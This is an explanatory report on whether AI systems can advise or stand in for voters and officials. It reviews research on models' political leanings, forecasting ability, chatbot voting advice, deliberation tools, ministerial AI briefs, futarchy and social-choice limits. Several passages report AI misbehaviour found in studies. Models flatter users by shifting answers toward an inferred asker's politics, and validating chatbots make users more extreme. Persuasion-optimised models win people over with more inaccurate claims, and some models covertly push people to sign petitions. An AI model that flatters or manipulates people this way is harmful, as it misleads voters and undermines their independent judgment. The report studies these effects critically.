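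The experiment shows that when an AI is instructed to judge a voter's long-term welfare, its own views can influence the vote it chooses for her. How much harm this does depends on those views. If the AI has sound beliefs about what policies do, its influence would correct her mistakes about which policies achieve her goals, but it would still be inappropriate on questions of value.

### Political slant in newer models

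Newer models also tend to lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models role-play 20 scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, but its answers varied too much to distinguish this from zero. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), most of the larger models were economically left-wing and socially libertarian on the Political Compass questionnaire. Small models' answers depended too little on the content of the questions to show much of a position.

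*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) repeats a common criticism of such research, that it relies on abstract questionnaires designed for people, which reveal little about the work a model would do for a politician or a voter. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel found a more specific reason for caution in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same political questions and changed only what the asker said about himself.

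When the asker's politics were not given, the models' answers to 500 strongly partisan questions were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. When the asker said he was a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%, which put all six models closer to Republicans. When he said he was a progressive Democrat, the answers moved only slightly further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. This fits the idea that models lean left in tests partly because they assume the tester is a left-leaning academic, though what a model reports about itself may not explain its behaviour.

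This need not contradict Fulay and colleagues' results, in which trustees moved Republicans to the left, because a Republican who asks for a model's view is making a different request from a designer who asks it to score a Republican's welfare. The two experiments also used different models, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, the wording of the task could determine whether the same voter gets a conservative or a liberal vote, and neither would be reliable evidence of what is good for her. An AI that adopts her politics is again acting as a delegate and will not correct her mistakes.

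Companies are trying to reduce the slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training the chatbot to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company also rewrote Claude's standing instructions, which now tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and be able to explain each side's case in terms that side would recognise. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, according to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

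Anthropic designed the test it used to grade its own product and its competitors', although its own did not come first. Even an impartial test of this kind would not measure how a model votes, which matters most in a trustee. A chatbot can explain both sides of an immigration bill fairly without choosing one, but a trustee has to vote yes or no. The better a company trains a model to withhold its opinion, the less users will know about the opinion that decides the vote.

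### Do the models know what policies do?

Questionnaires measure opinions, but a trustee also needs correct beliefs about cause and effect, some of which researchers can check against published findings. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues took 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals and gave 20 models a description of the setting for each. The models had to predict whether a policy raised an outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had a mixed effect. For 1,056 of the findings, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, free-market supporters typically expect a minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect employment to hold up.

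Models from companies that keep their code private, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, correctly answered 74.5% of the questions about uncontested findings, but only 60.8% of those about findings on which political camps disagree. Freely downloadable models did worse on both. Random guessing among the four answers would be right 25% of the time.

The models also made errors more often when the research supported the market view. Among findings that matched one camp's expectation, the private companies' models were right 72.5% of the time when the research supported the interventionist view and 64.1% when it supported the market view. The gap was 14.2 points for the downloadable models, and 17 of the 20 models had a gap in this direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions, and were slightly more accurate when the research supported the market view. The difference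 remained when Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty and when they reworded the question.

Lee and colleagues call this ideological bias, but part of it may be guesswork. In their data, the research supported the interventionist side 57.7% of the time, and the models' predictions favoured that side 59.5% of the time. A model with no political bias that could answer 35% of the questions without guessing, and guessed the rest in proportion to the published results, would correctly predict 72.5% of the interventionist findings and 62.5% of the market ones. Those figures are very close to the accuracy of the private companies' models, though the calculation ignores guesses that match neither side. A model could learn the balance of published results from the journals without any political bias.

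Whatever causes the pattern, such a model would more often miss cases where a government programme backfires than cases where one works, and this systematic error could affect every voter who relied on it. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 points, and was only one point in trade. Economists and the public have long disagreed about trade, so an AI might be a fairly balanced judge of some questions where voters' own errors lean one way.

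There is little direct evidence on whether economists would do better. *EconCausal* (2025), which introduced the collection of findings that Lee and colleagues extended, compared models with three economists, who answered ten questions per task. The economists scored lower than the models on the first task, but three people are too few to represent a profession. The models may also have seen the papers behind the questions during training, whereas a government deciding on a new policy has no published result to draw on.

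### How well AI forecasts events

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of recall, because the answers don't exist when forecasters make their predictions. They also score forecasts by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09.

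In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower scores are better). By July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which draws questions from public data series and prediction markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

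Metaculus' own comparison earlier in the year was slightly less favourable to AI. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 1.25 points a question, about the difference between giving the correct outcome an 80% chance and giving it 79%. The gap was not statistically significant, and a year before, the AI team had trailed by 20 points. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI individually.

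Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the claim that AI matches superforecasters rests on forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. They worked largely alone and seldom updated those forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and plans a new round with human forecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a Telling the Future columnist who works with an AI forecasting company, likewise compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

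Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. When GPT-4.5 saw market prices, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. In a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, an AI forecaster matched the market but didn't beat it, and its explanations cited market prices. Copying can't easily explain AI's success on questions taken from data series, where there is usually no market price to copy. But if AI does rely on market prices, that would matter a great deal in policy, because nobody runs a liquid market on what a zoning law will do over twenty years.

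Despite these doubts, AI systems answer short-term forecasting questions with clear answers about as well as skilled human forecasters, and few voters could match them. An AI adviser could therefore be very useful when a voter's mistake comes from a wrong belief about something that will soon become public, such as next year's inflation or the number of building permits. Mantic, a British start-up whose software makes such forecasts, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

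### From predicting events to choosing policies

Forecasters in tournaments typically predict things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. A good forecaster might have given Question 7 about an even chance of passing with no idea how many homes it would add. Choosing a policy requires comparing what would happen with it and without it, and only one of those ever happens.

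Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on this kind of conditional question than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts interviewed there think AI still trails the best human forecasters on such questions, but expect it to improve gradually.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that towns allowing small lots build 100 homes a year and other towns build 60. It would then be accurate to forecast that a town will build 100 homes a year if it allows small lots. But if growing towns are the most likely to change their rules, and they would have built 95 homes anyway, the policy adds only 5. A trustee that based its vote on the apparent gain of 40 would overestimate the policy's effect, even though its forecasts were accurate.

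An AI could try to separate the two by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, including how fast a town was already growing. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Real economies are harder to predict than games, so good results in Freeciv would only be a start.

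Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger report in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) that more capable models sometimes make worse long-range forecasts. They gave models a series of past numbers and asked for a range of future values. With American measles cases from before the vaccine, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead and worse twenty weeks ahead. The same reversal appeared with Covid cases, hyperinflation, and house prices three years after the end of 2005. The more capable models spotted rapid growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, which made their forecasts much worse when the growth stopped. Where growth was steady and then collapsed, they kept their usual advantage.

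Most of these models received unlabelled numbers and had little time to reason, so a real adviser would have more context and more time. Labelling the data as Covid cases in a particular country removed the problem for those data. Labelling hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models could describe the history when Merrill and colleagues asked them directly. Given Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

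The usual tests would have missed this. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a value would pass some threshold, the more capable models looked better. Good scores on yes-or-no questions are therefore weak evidence that an AI should decide how many hospital beds to build for an epidemic, where the size of an overestimate matters.

Better forecasts also don't show whether the AI has the right goals. The AI official in the earlier example had a 70% chance of having the right goals and an 80% chance of identifying the policy that better served its goals, so it chose the right policy 62% of the time. Raising the accuracy of its analysis to 95% increases that to only 68%, and perfect analysis increases it to 70%. If an AI's goals were more likely wrong than right, it would do more harm as its analysis improved.

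*Economic World Model* (2026) compares a language model that chose tax and pension policies directly with one that could first try them out in a simulated economy. The researchers told both to maximise national output, and the model with the simulator did better by that measure in both policy areas, with and without an epidemic. On pensions, it chose a later retirement age and, after the first years, generally lower contributions. People worked more hours, and their consumption rose only modestly. A worker who would have preferred more years of retirement could therefore vote against the policy even if they accepted the simulation's results.

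## Can AI advice correct voters and leave them the decision?

An AI adviser could show that worker the simulated effects of a later retirement age and let her decide how much her free time is worth. Advice is attractive mainly because the AI corrects her beliefs about what a policy does, while she chooses the goal and can ignore the advice if she distrusts it. How much the option to ignore advice protects her depends on how well people notice bad advice.

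### What people learn from chatbots

The best evidence that chatbots inform voters comes from Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues report randomised trials with 2,858 people, comparing those who researched political issues with a chatbot and those who searched the web. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. Chatbots may still have a practical advantage if some people ask them questions they would never have bothered to look up.

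Chatbots can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a model that argued against their particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Friedman attributes false beliefs to a lack of counterarguments, and this result fits his explanation better than Caplan's, which would have predicted more resistance.

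Other research relies on people's own reports of what they learned. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a prototype voting-advice chatbot typically gave 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better, and those who already liked AI reported larger gains. Such ratings deserve little weight, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that inaccurate claims from a conversation partner were as strongly associated with feeling one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) used a better measure, testing people in the United States and India on issues such as crime and unemployment before and after they talked to a chatbot. It concluded that people's engagement mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. If so, chatbots will do the least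 for inattentive voters, who most need correcting.

### Advice on which party to choose

Voters also ask chatbots whom to vote for. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki tested the answers during Japan's 2026 snap election, as Hall describes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026). They invented 36,300 voters who differed in gender, region and political views, and asked four AI models in Japanese which party each voter should support. Changing a voter's position on a single policy moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points.

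Hall finds this reasonable, because advice should depend on what a voter wants. But it also makes the advice only as good as the voter's opinion of that one policy. Suppose a woman opposes higher defence spending because she wrongly believes it would double her taxes. The models would steer her to a party that also opposes the spending, repeating her mistake as an AI delegate would.

The models also did a poor job of matching voters to parties. They overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although it holds only about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house and several other parties took broadly similar positions on the issues tested. Hall and Miyazaki repeated the basic experiment with newer models from four companies and got much the same result. Hall's tentative explanation is that the party's daily newspaper is free online, while Japan's main newspapers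 block the programs that collect text for AI. When he and Miyazaki asked the models to sort web pages into journalism and public relations, the models often classed the party's site as journalism.

The Dutch data protection authority found similar bunching before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It compared four chatbots with the country's established online voting guides and reported that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even for voter profiles that matched their programmes. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

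The established guides have better data than chatbots. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which voters used over 21 million times in 2021, and the Dutch StemWijzer compare voters' answers to fixed questions with positions that the parties and independent experts supplied. Hall suggests publishing such data in a form that chatbots can read. That would probably fix much of the mismatching, but it wouldn't correct the voter's wrong belief about her taxes.

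To correct a voter's mistakes, an adviser would have to check political claims against the evidence, which today's chatbots mostly avoid. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional election in Florida, it declined to recommend anyone and listed the candidates' own claims side by side without checking them against voting records. Hall would prefer an adviser that accepts the voter's values as she states them, investigates whether candidates act on their promises, and tells her plainly when a disagreement is about facts and what the evidence shows. This design separates errors about means from disputes about ends, and it is the most promising way to correct mistakes without taking over the decision. But the adviser has to be right about the disputed facts, and Lee and colleagues found that models often get politically contested economic findings wrong.

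### Helping groups deliberate

AI can also help citizens discuss politics with each other. In an early experiment, reported in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an AI assistant suggested rewordings to people arguing online about a divisive political topic. They could send a suggestion, edit their message or keep what they had written. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more committed to hearing out the other side.

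The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one statement. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

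In experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated its statements clearer and less biased, and group members' opinions moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants whom the researchers paid to do well, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

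However, the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that Question 7 would add 10,000 homes a year, a statement of their common ground will contain the same error, and its clear wording may make it more convincing. Landemore argues that group members who know different things could correct one another, but the experiments measured whether people converged, not whether their views became more accurate.

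Later versions rely less on people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained models to stand in for participants in this kind of exercise. AI representatives already do this on the Habermolt website with little correction from their users, so a discussion tool has become a form of delegation there without anyone deciding that it should.

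### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Other researchers have asked whether AI can help people accept a decision they opposed, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other participants arranged by their predicted support for each proposal, and listened to recordings of people with different views explaining the experiences that shaped those views. The researchers then told everyone that the vote had gone against them.

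The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77 among people who had not been interviewed, both large effects. Among those who had been interviewed, trust rose by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. The interview itself made people feel more heard.

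Participants who saw the chart also said they had learned more and changed their views a little, but their measured support for the policies did not change detectably. The process therefore did little to correct any mistaken opinions on either side about a $30 minimum wage.

The researchers also staged the majorities by choosing which profiles to display, so that the crowd always appeared to disagree with the viewer. Supporters and opponents of the same proposal therefore saw opposite results. This was a sensible way to study losing, but the chart made people trust outcomes that the researchers had fixed in advance. A government could use the same design to win acceptance for a good decision or a bad one, so the losers' trust isn't evidence that a decision was good. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

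### Advice to ministers

Some governments are trying AI advice on their own decisions. Oleksandr Borniakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, says an AI system now automatically reviews the government's decisions and produces a table for each. According to 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок*, the table rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative, and names any financial or industrial group that stands to benefit. Borniakov expects the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to eventually get such a table for every bill and government decision, as dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence makes a sign for each government decision* reports.

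This could reduce the influence of interest groups, which Caplan's critics partly blame for protectionism. A minister who sees that a decree helps one steel company at the public's expense can ask why, and publishing the tables would let voters ask too. But nobody has released figures on how often the tables are right. In an interview quoted in Слово's *Решения украинского правительства проверяет искусственный интеллект*, Borniakov says the output can't be called reliable information and that his team is still testing it.

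A single rating for "citizens" also hides how a measure affects different groups. A measure like Question 7 would help young buyers and annoy some of their neighbours, and the system would have to weigh the two groups against each other before rating it "positive". The minister would see only the result. According to 24tv.ua, AI could also draft a national budget to meet targets such as 2% growth, protected military spending and higher pay for soldiers. People would still approve such a budget, but the system would make most of the thousands of choices in it.

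Bulgaria's experiment is much smaller. At a technology conference in Sofia in June 2026, the innovation minister, Ivan Vasilev, invited a humanoid robot called Robert to be his adviser. БНТ's *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots* (2026) describes this as the launch of an advisory council made up entirely of AI systems that have no power to make decisions. AZERTAC's *Innovation ministry to create advisory council of robots* (2026) reports only that the minister announced plans for a council, and that he would also invite Sophia, another robot, and robot developers from around the world.

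The ministry defends the council by arguing that such systems can process information without fatigue, political interests or institutional bias. They don't tire, but the other two claims are doubtful, since AI models tend to have political leanings and the companies that train them have interests of their own. The council has more value as publicity than as evidence, because it has so far produced no advice that anyone could evaluate.

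### Advice that flatters

An AI adviser can fail by telling users what they already believe or want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did this with self-described conservatives.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a chatbot that validated people's political views made those views more extreme and made people more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants still preferred the validating chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as heavily biased.

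A sycophantic adviser therefore makes a voter surer of her mistake and less likely to notice evidence against it. Companies also have a commercial reason to supply an adviser that users enjoy. Costello and colleagues got their good results by instructing the model to disagree, which a voter at home rarely does. She could ask for the best case against her position, and this would probably help, but the people most confident in a false belief have the least reason to try it.

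### Persuasion that does not depend on truth

The opposite failure occurs when a chatbot is used to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a larger effect than seven other approaches had, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

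This result is less encouraging than it first appears, because the instructions and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People seem to be persuaded by the quantity of apparent evidence.

Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 support this reading. They compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

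People in these conversations could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. This is a serious problem for the idea that advice is safe because people can reject it, since these listeners had little ability to tell which parts to reject.

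There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also volunteered for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters will not give a campaign's chatbot that much time. Each conversation presented only one side, whereas a real campaign has at least two, and rival chatbots might partly offset each other's effects.

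The fading of AI's influence helps less when the vote is next week, and it gives campaigns a reason to keep talking to people. The influence can also extend beyond opinions to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers told models to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim. One simple defence is to warn people before the conversation starts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning first and found that it gave some protection. A warning makes people more cautious, which is useful against a manipulator but could also make them dismiss a chatbot's corrections.

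### Can an assembly catch bad advice?

Like AI, human experts misremember, overstate their confidence and slip their own values into their recommendations, and parliaments have long had procedures for coping with these faults. In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Špecián (2024) argues that the same procedures can cope with AI. He imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives who consult AI advisers, debate the problem and then vote. An AI is available at any hour, can explain specialist language plainly, and can connect economics with law or engineering, while a human expert would stay within one field. Each member can also ask the AI her own questions, whereas today the whole assembly hears the same witness.

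On this account, debate is the first filter for bad advice. A member who repeats an AI's claim has to justify it to opponents who want to find fault, and several rounds of discussion bring hidden value judgments into the open. Some bad advice will get through, but Špecián expects those errors to be mostly random and particular to individual members, so they tend to cancel out in the vote.

That last step fails if members use the same adviser, because the jury theorem requires independent errors and a shared adviser makes their errors correlated. In an assembly of 301 members who each have a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time if their errors are independent. If they all instead follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, each member becomes much more accurate, but the assembly is right only 90% of the time.

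This can happen even if only some members follow the AI. When the AI is wrong, the members who ignore it still split 60 to 40 for the right answer, but the wrong answer wins once more than a sixth of the assembly follows the AI.

By the same arithmetic, a shared adviser can improve the vote. Suppose the members have a common misconception, and each has only a 45% chance of being right. Without advice, the majority is right about 4% of the time. If everyone follows the AI, the majority is right 90% of the time, and when the AI is correct, the vote usually tips once about one member in eleven follows it. A shared adviser is therefore most useful where people's errors already lean one way, as they do on the size of the foreign aid budget, and most harmful where their errors are scattered and voting was working well. But an assembly can't easily tell which situation it is in.

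Špecián proposes using several models, and expects unreliable claims to show up as disagreement between them. This would help if the models made different mistakes. The Japanese results are discouraging because models from competing companies recommended the same small party to left-leaning voters, presumably drawing on many of the same pages. Agreement between models is weak evidence of truth when they share sources.

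His proposal to make AI advisers argue against each other and publish dissenting opinions looks stronger. A dissent can expose a weak assumption even when both models would have made the same recommendation if asked separately. The proposal would also counter flattery. Members who consult a sycophantic AI in private will each hear the best case for their own party's position. That keeps one error from spreading through the assembly but leaves every party's existing errors in place. The AI's persuasive advantage disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed, so an assembly could also limit how much its advisers say, as it limits speaking time.

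Špecián deliberately leaves general elections out of his argument, and little of it carries over to them. Voters who consult a chatbot mostly do so alone, don't have to defend its claims to an opponent, and vote once. The defences are therefore weakest in general elections, where the most people are likely to share an adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that whoever controls a widely used model could also influence many votes by choosing which positions it will argue for.

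### When does advice become delegation?

Ukraine and Bulgaria both promise that people will make the final decision. The value of that promise depends on what people do with the advice. Suppose an official receives recommendations on yes-or-no questions from an AI that is right 90% of the time. She rejects 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, choosing the other option each time. She is exercising judgment, since she is six times as likely to reject bad advice as good. Yet her decisions are right only 88.5% of the time, slightly less than the 90% she would get by approving everything.

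When an AI is right 90% of the time, its right recommendations are nine times as common as its wrong ones. A voter who reviews them improves the result only if she is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI is right 60% of the time, that threshold falls to one and a half times. As the AI gets better, it becomes harder for her to add anything, and approving whatever it recommends looks more sensible. Advice can therefore turn into delegation even if voters aren't lazy and the law doesn't change.

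This reasoning applies only to questions that have a correct answer the AI is better placed to find. It gives the official no reason to defer on how to weigh young buyers against their neighbours, where a 90% success rate has no clear meaning. But if a brief combines a forecast and a value judgment in one rating, she may easily defer on both. A brief that reported them separately, listed the effects on each group and gave no overall verdict would leave her a decision that she can make better than the AI.

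A government could also measure how much it has delegated. Officials could record a provisional decision before reading the AI's report, and the ministry could count how often they change it afterward. The ministry could also plant known errors in practice reports and see how many officials catch. If officials nearly always adopt the AI's recommendation, and follow planted errors as readily as sound advice, the AI is making the decisions even if the law assigns them to officials. A comparable sign of delegation among voters is that someone would have voted differently if the chatbot had said something else, and cannot explain why the chatbot was right.

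## Who sets the objective the AI pursues?

An official who adopts an AI's overall rating of a bill is also deferring to whoever decided what the rating measures. If voters choose that measure, their mistakes can still affect the ratings. An electorate that wrongly blames imports for unemployment might tell the AI to keep imports low, and the AI would do so more efficiently than a politician. If economists, ministers or the company that built the system choose the measure instead, they gain much of the power that voters gave up.

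The dilemma is mild for a narrow task with a goal most people accept, such as keeping inflation near a target that politicians have set. It is much worse for a housing or finance ministry, which has many goals that compete for the same money. Researchers have tried to avoid the dilemma by letting voters choose the goals and others choose the means, by inferring the goals from votes, by writing down a formula for welfare, and by working out what people would want if they were better informed.

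### Voting on goals and betting on means

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known division of labour in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Under his system, called futarchy, elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

Each proposal would have two markets, in which people trade assets that pay out according to the nation's measured welfare at some later date. Trades in one market count only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. Suppose traders price welfare in ten years at 52 points with a zoning reform and 50 without it. The reform becomes law, so the exchange cancels all trades in the second market. Ten years later, it pays traders in the first market according to measured welfare. An AI forecaster could trade in these markets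 or replace them.

Hanson thinks that democracies fail largely because they use available information poorly, and that people can say what they want without knowing how to get it. If he is right, futarchy would correct many mistakes about means. A voter who greatly overestimated how many homes Question 7 would add could do no harm, because nobody would ask for her estimate. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, already uses such markets to decide on proposals, with the price of its own token as the measure. But token holders mostly agree that they want the price to rise, while citizens share no comparable goal.

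The main difficulty is that voters' goals often include beliefs about how to achieve other goals. Suppose a country measures welfare as an index of national income plus twice an index of steel employment. A tariff that lowers the income index by three points and raises the steel index by two would increase measured welfare by one point, so it would become law. The tariff serves voters if they care about steel towns for their own sake, but if they included steel only because they think it makes the country rich, the tariff harms them, and accurate forecasting will put their mistake into law. The formula is the same in both cases, so neither the traders nor an AI could tell which case applied.

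A constitution could restrict the measure to things that people value in themselves, such as health or free time. Somebody would then have to decide whether something like home ownership is valuable in itself or only as a route to security, and that person would have a lot of power. People also discover some of their goals by looking at particular policies. A homeowner may not know how much she values local control of zoning until she sees how many homes it prevents. Hanson leaves the measure to elected representatives, who could amend it after such discoveries, but each amendment could also bring in voters' misconceptions.

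Futarchy also relies on conditional forecasts, which can credit a zoning reform with growth that would have happened anyway. Even so, it would probably reduce errors about policy details, which voters have little reason to study. It does much less to correct errors so widespread that legislators would write them into the measure it uses to judge policies.

### Learning the goal from votes

An AI could learn from how people vote on results instead of following written goals. Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an online investment game with real money.

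Four players each received some coins, with one usually receiving more than the others. Each player chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among the players. After playing under two rules, the players voted for the one they preferred. Three of the rules came from political philosophy. The table shows how each would divide the fund if one player started with 10 coins and contributed 5, while the other three started with 4 each and contributed all of them.

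| How the rule divides the fund | Richest player ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| By coins contributed | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The AI needed far more votes to design its own redistribution rule than people could supply, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to adjust the rule until it won as many of these simulated votes as possible. They then tested the rule on new human players.

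The AI's rule beat each of its three rivals, with somewhat over half to about two thirds of the vote. Like the last rule in the table, it rewarded people for the share of their own coins that they contributed, but it was harsher on free riders. Players who contributed less than roughly half of their coins got almost nothing back. The AI's rule also beat human referees who divided the money themselves.

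This is a real achievement, since nobody had to tell the AI what fairness meant. But the players had ideal conditions for judging a rule. They lived under both options, saw exactly what each paid them, and voted minutes later. Voters in a national election seldom have those conditions. An AI trained to win the American elections that Healy and Malhotra studied would have learned to spend on disaster relief and neglect preparedness. That would have been pandering in Maskin and Tirole's sense, and the AI would have had more data to guide it than any politician has.

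A rule that exploits a minority can also win votes. In a game with one rich player and three poorer ones, a rule that gave the whole fund to the poorer three could win by three votes to one, at least until the rich player stopped contributing. Koster and colleagues recognise the danger of majority tyranny and present their method as a way to design policies for people to consider, without recommending that an AI govern. An AI that needs votes could learn to change voters' opinions. In the investment game it could only change payments, but a system that also wrote to voters might win votes more easily through persuasion than through good policy.

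### Why rankings do not add up to one goal

Koster's players compared two rules at a time. With three or more options, majority voting may not produce a consistent objective. Suppose a town's three residents rank three goals. One ranks cheap housing first, then quiet streets, then low taxes. Another ranks quiet streets first, then low taxes, then cheap housing. The third ranks low taxes first, then cheap housing, then quiet streets. Two of the three prefer cheap housing to quiet streets, two prefer quiet streets to low taxes, and two prefer low taxes to cheap housing. An AI told to pursue the goal that a majority prefers to every other goal would have none to pursue, because a majority prefers some other goal to each one.

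The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that changing the voting rule can't entirely remove problems of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer X to Y whenever everyone does, and that its choice between X and Y depend only on how people rank those two. Any rule that meets both conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

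The second condition can fail under a scoring rule. Suppose five voters each give two points to their favourite use of a budget, one to the next and none to the last. Three rank housing first, schools second and roads third. The other two rank schools first, roads second and housing third. Schools win with seven points, housing gets six and roads get two. If the official who drew up the list had left out roads, which nobody ranks first, housing would have beaten schools by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore partly sets the objective.

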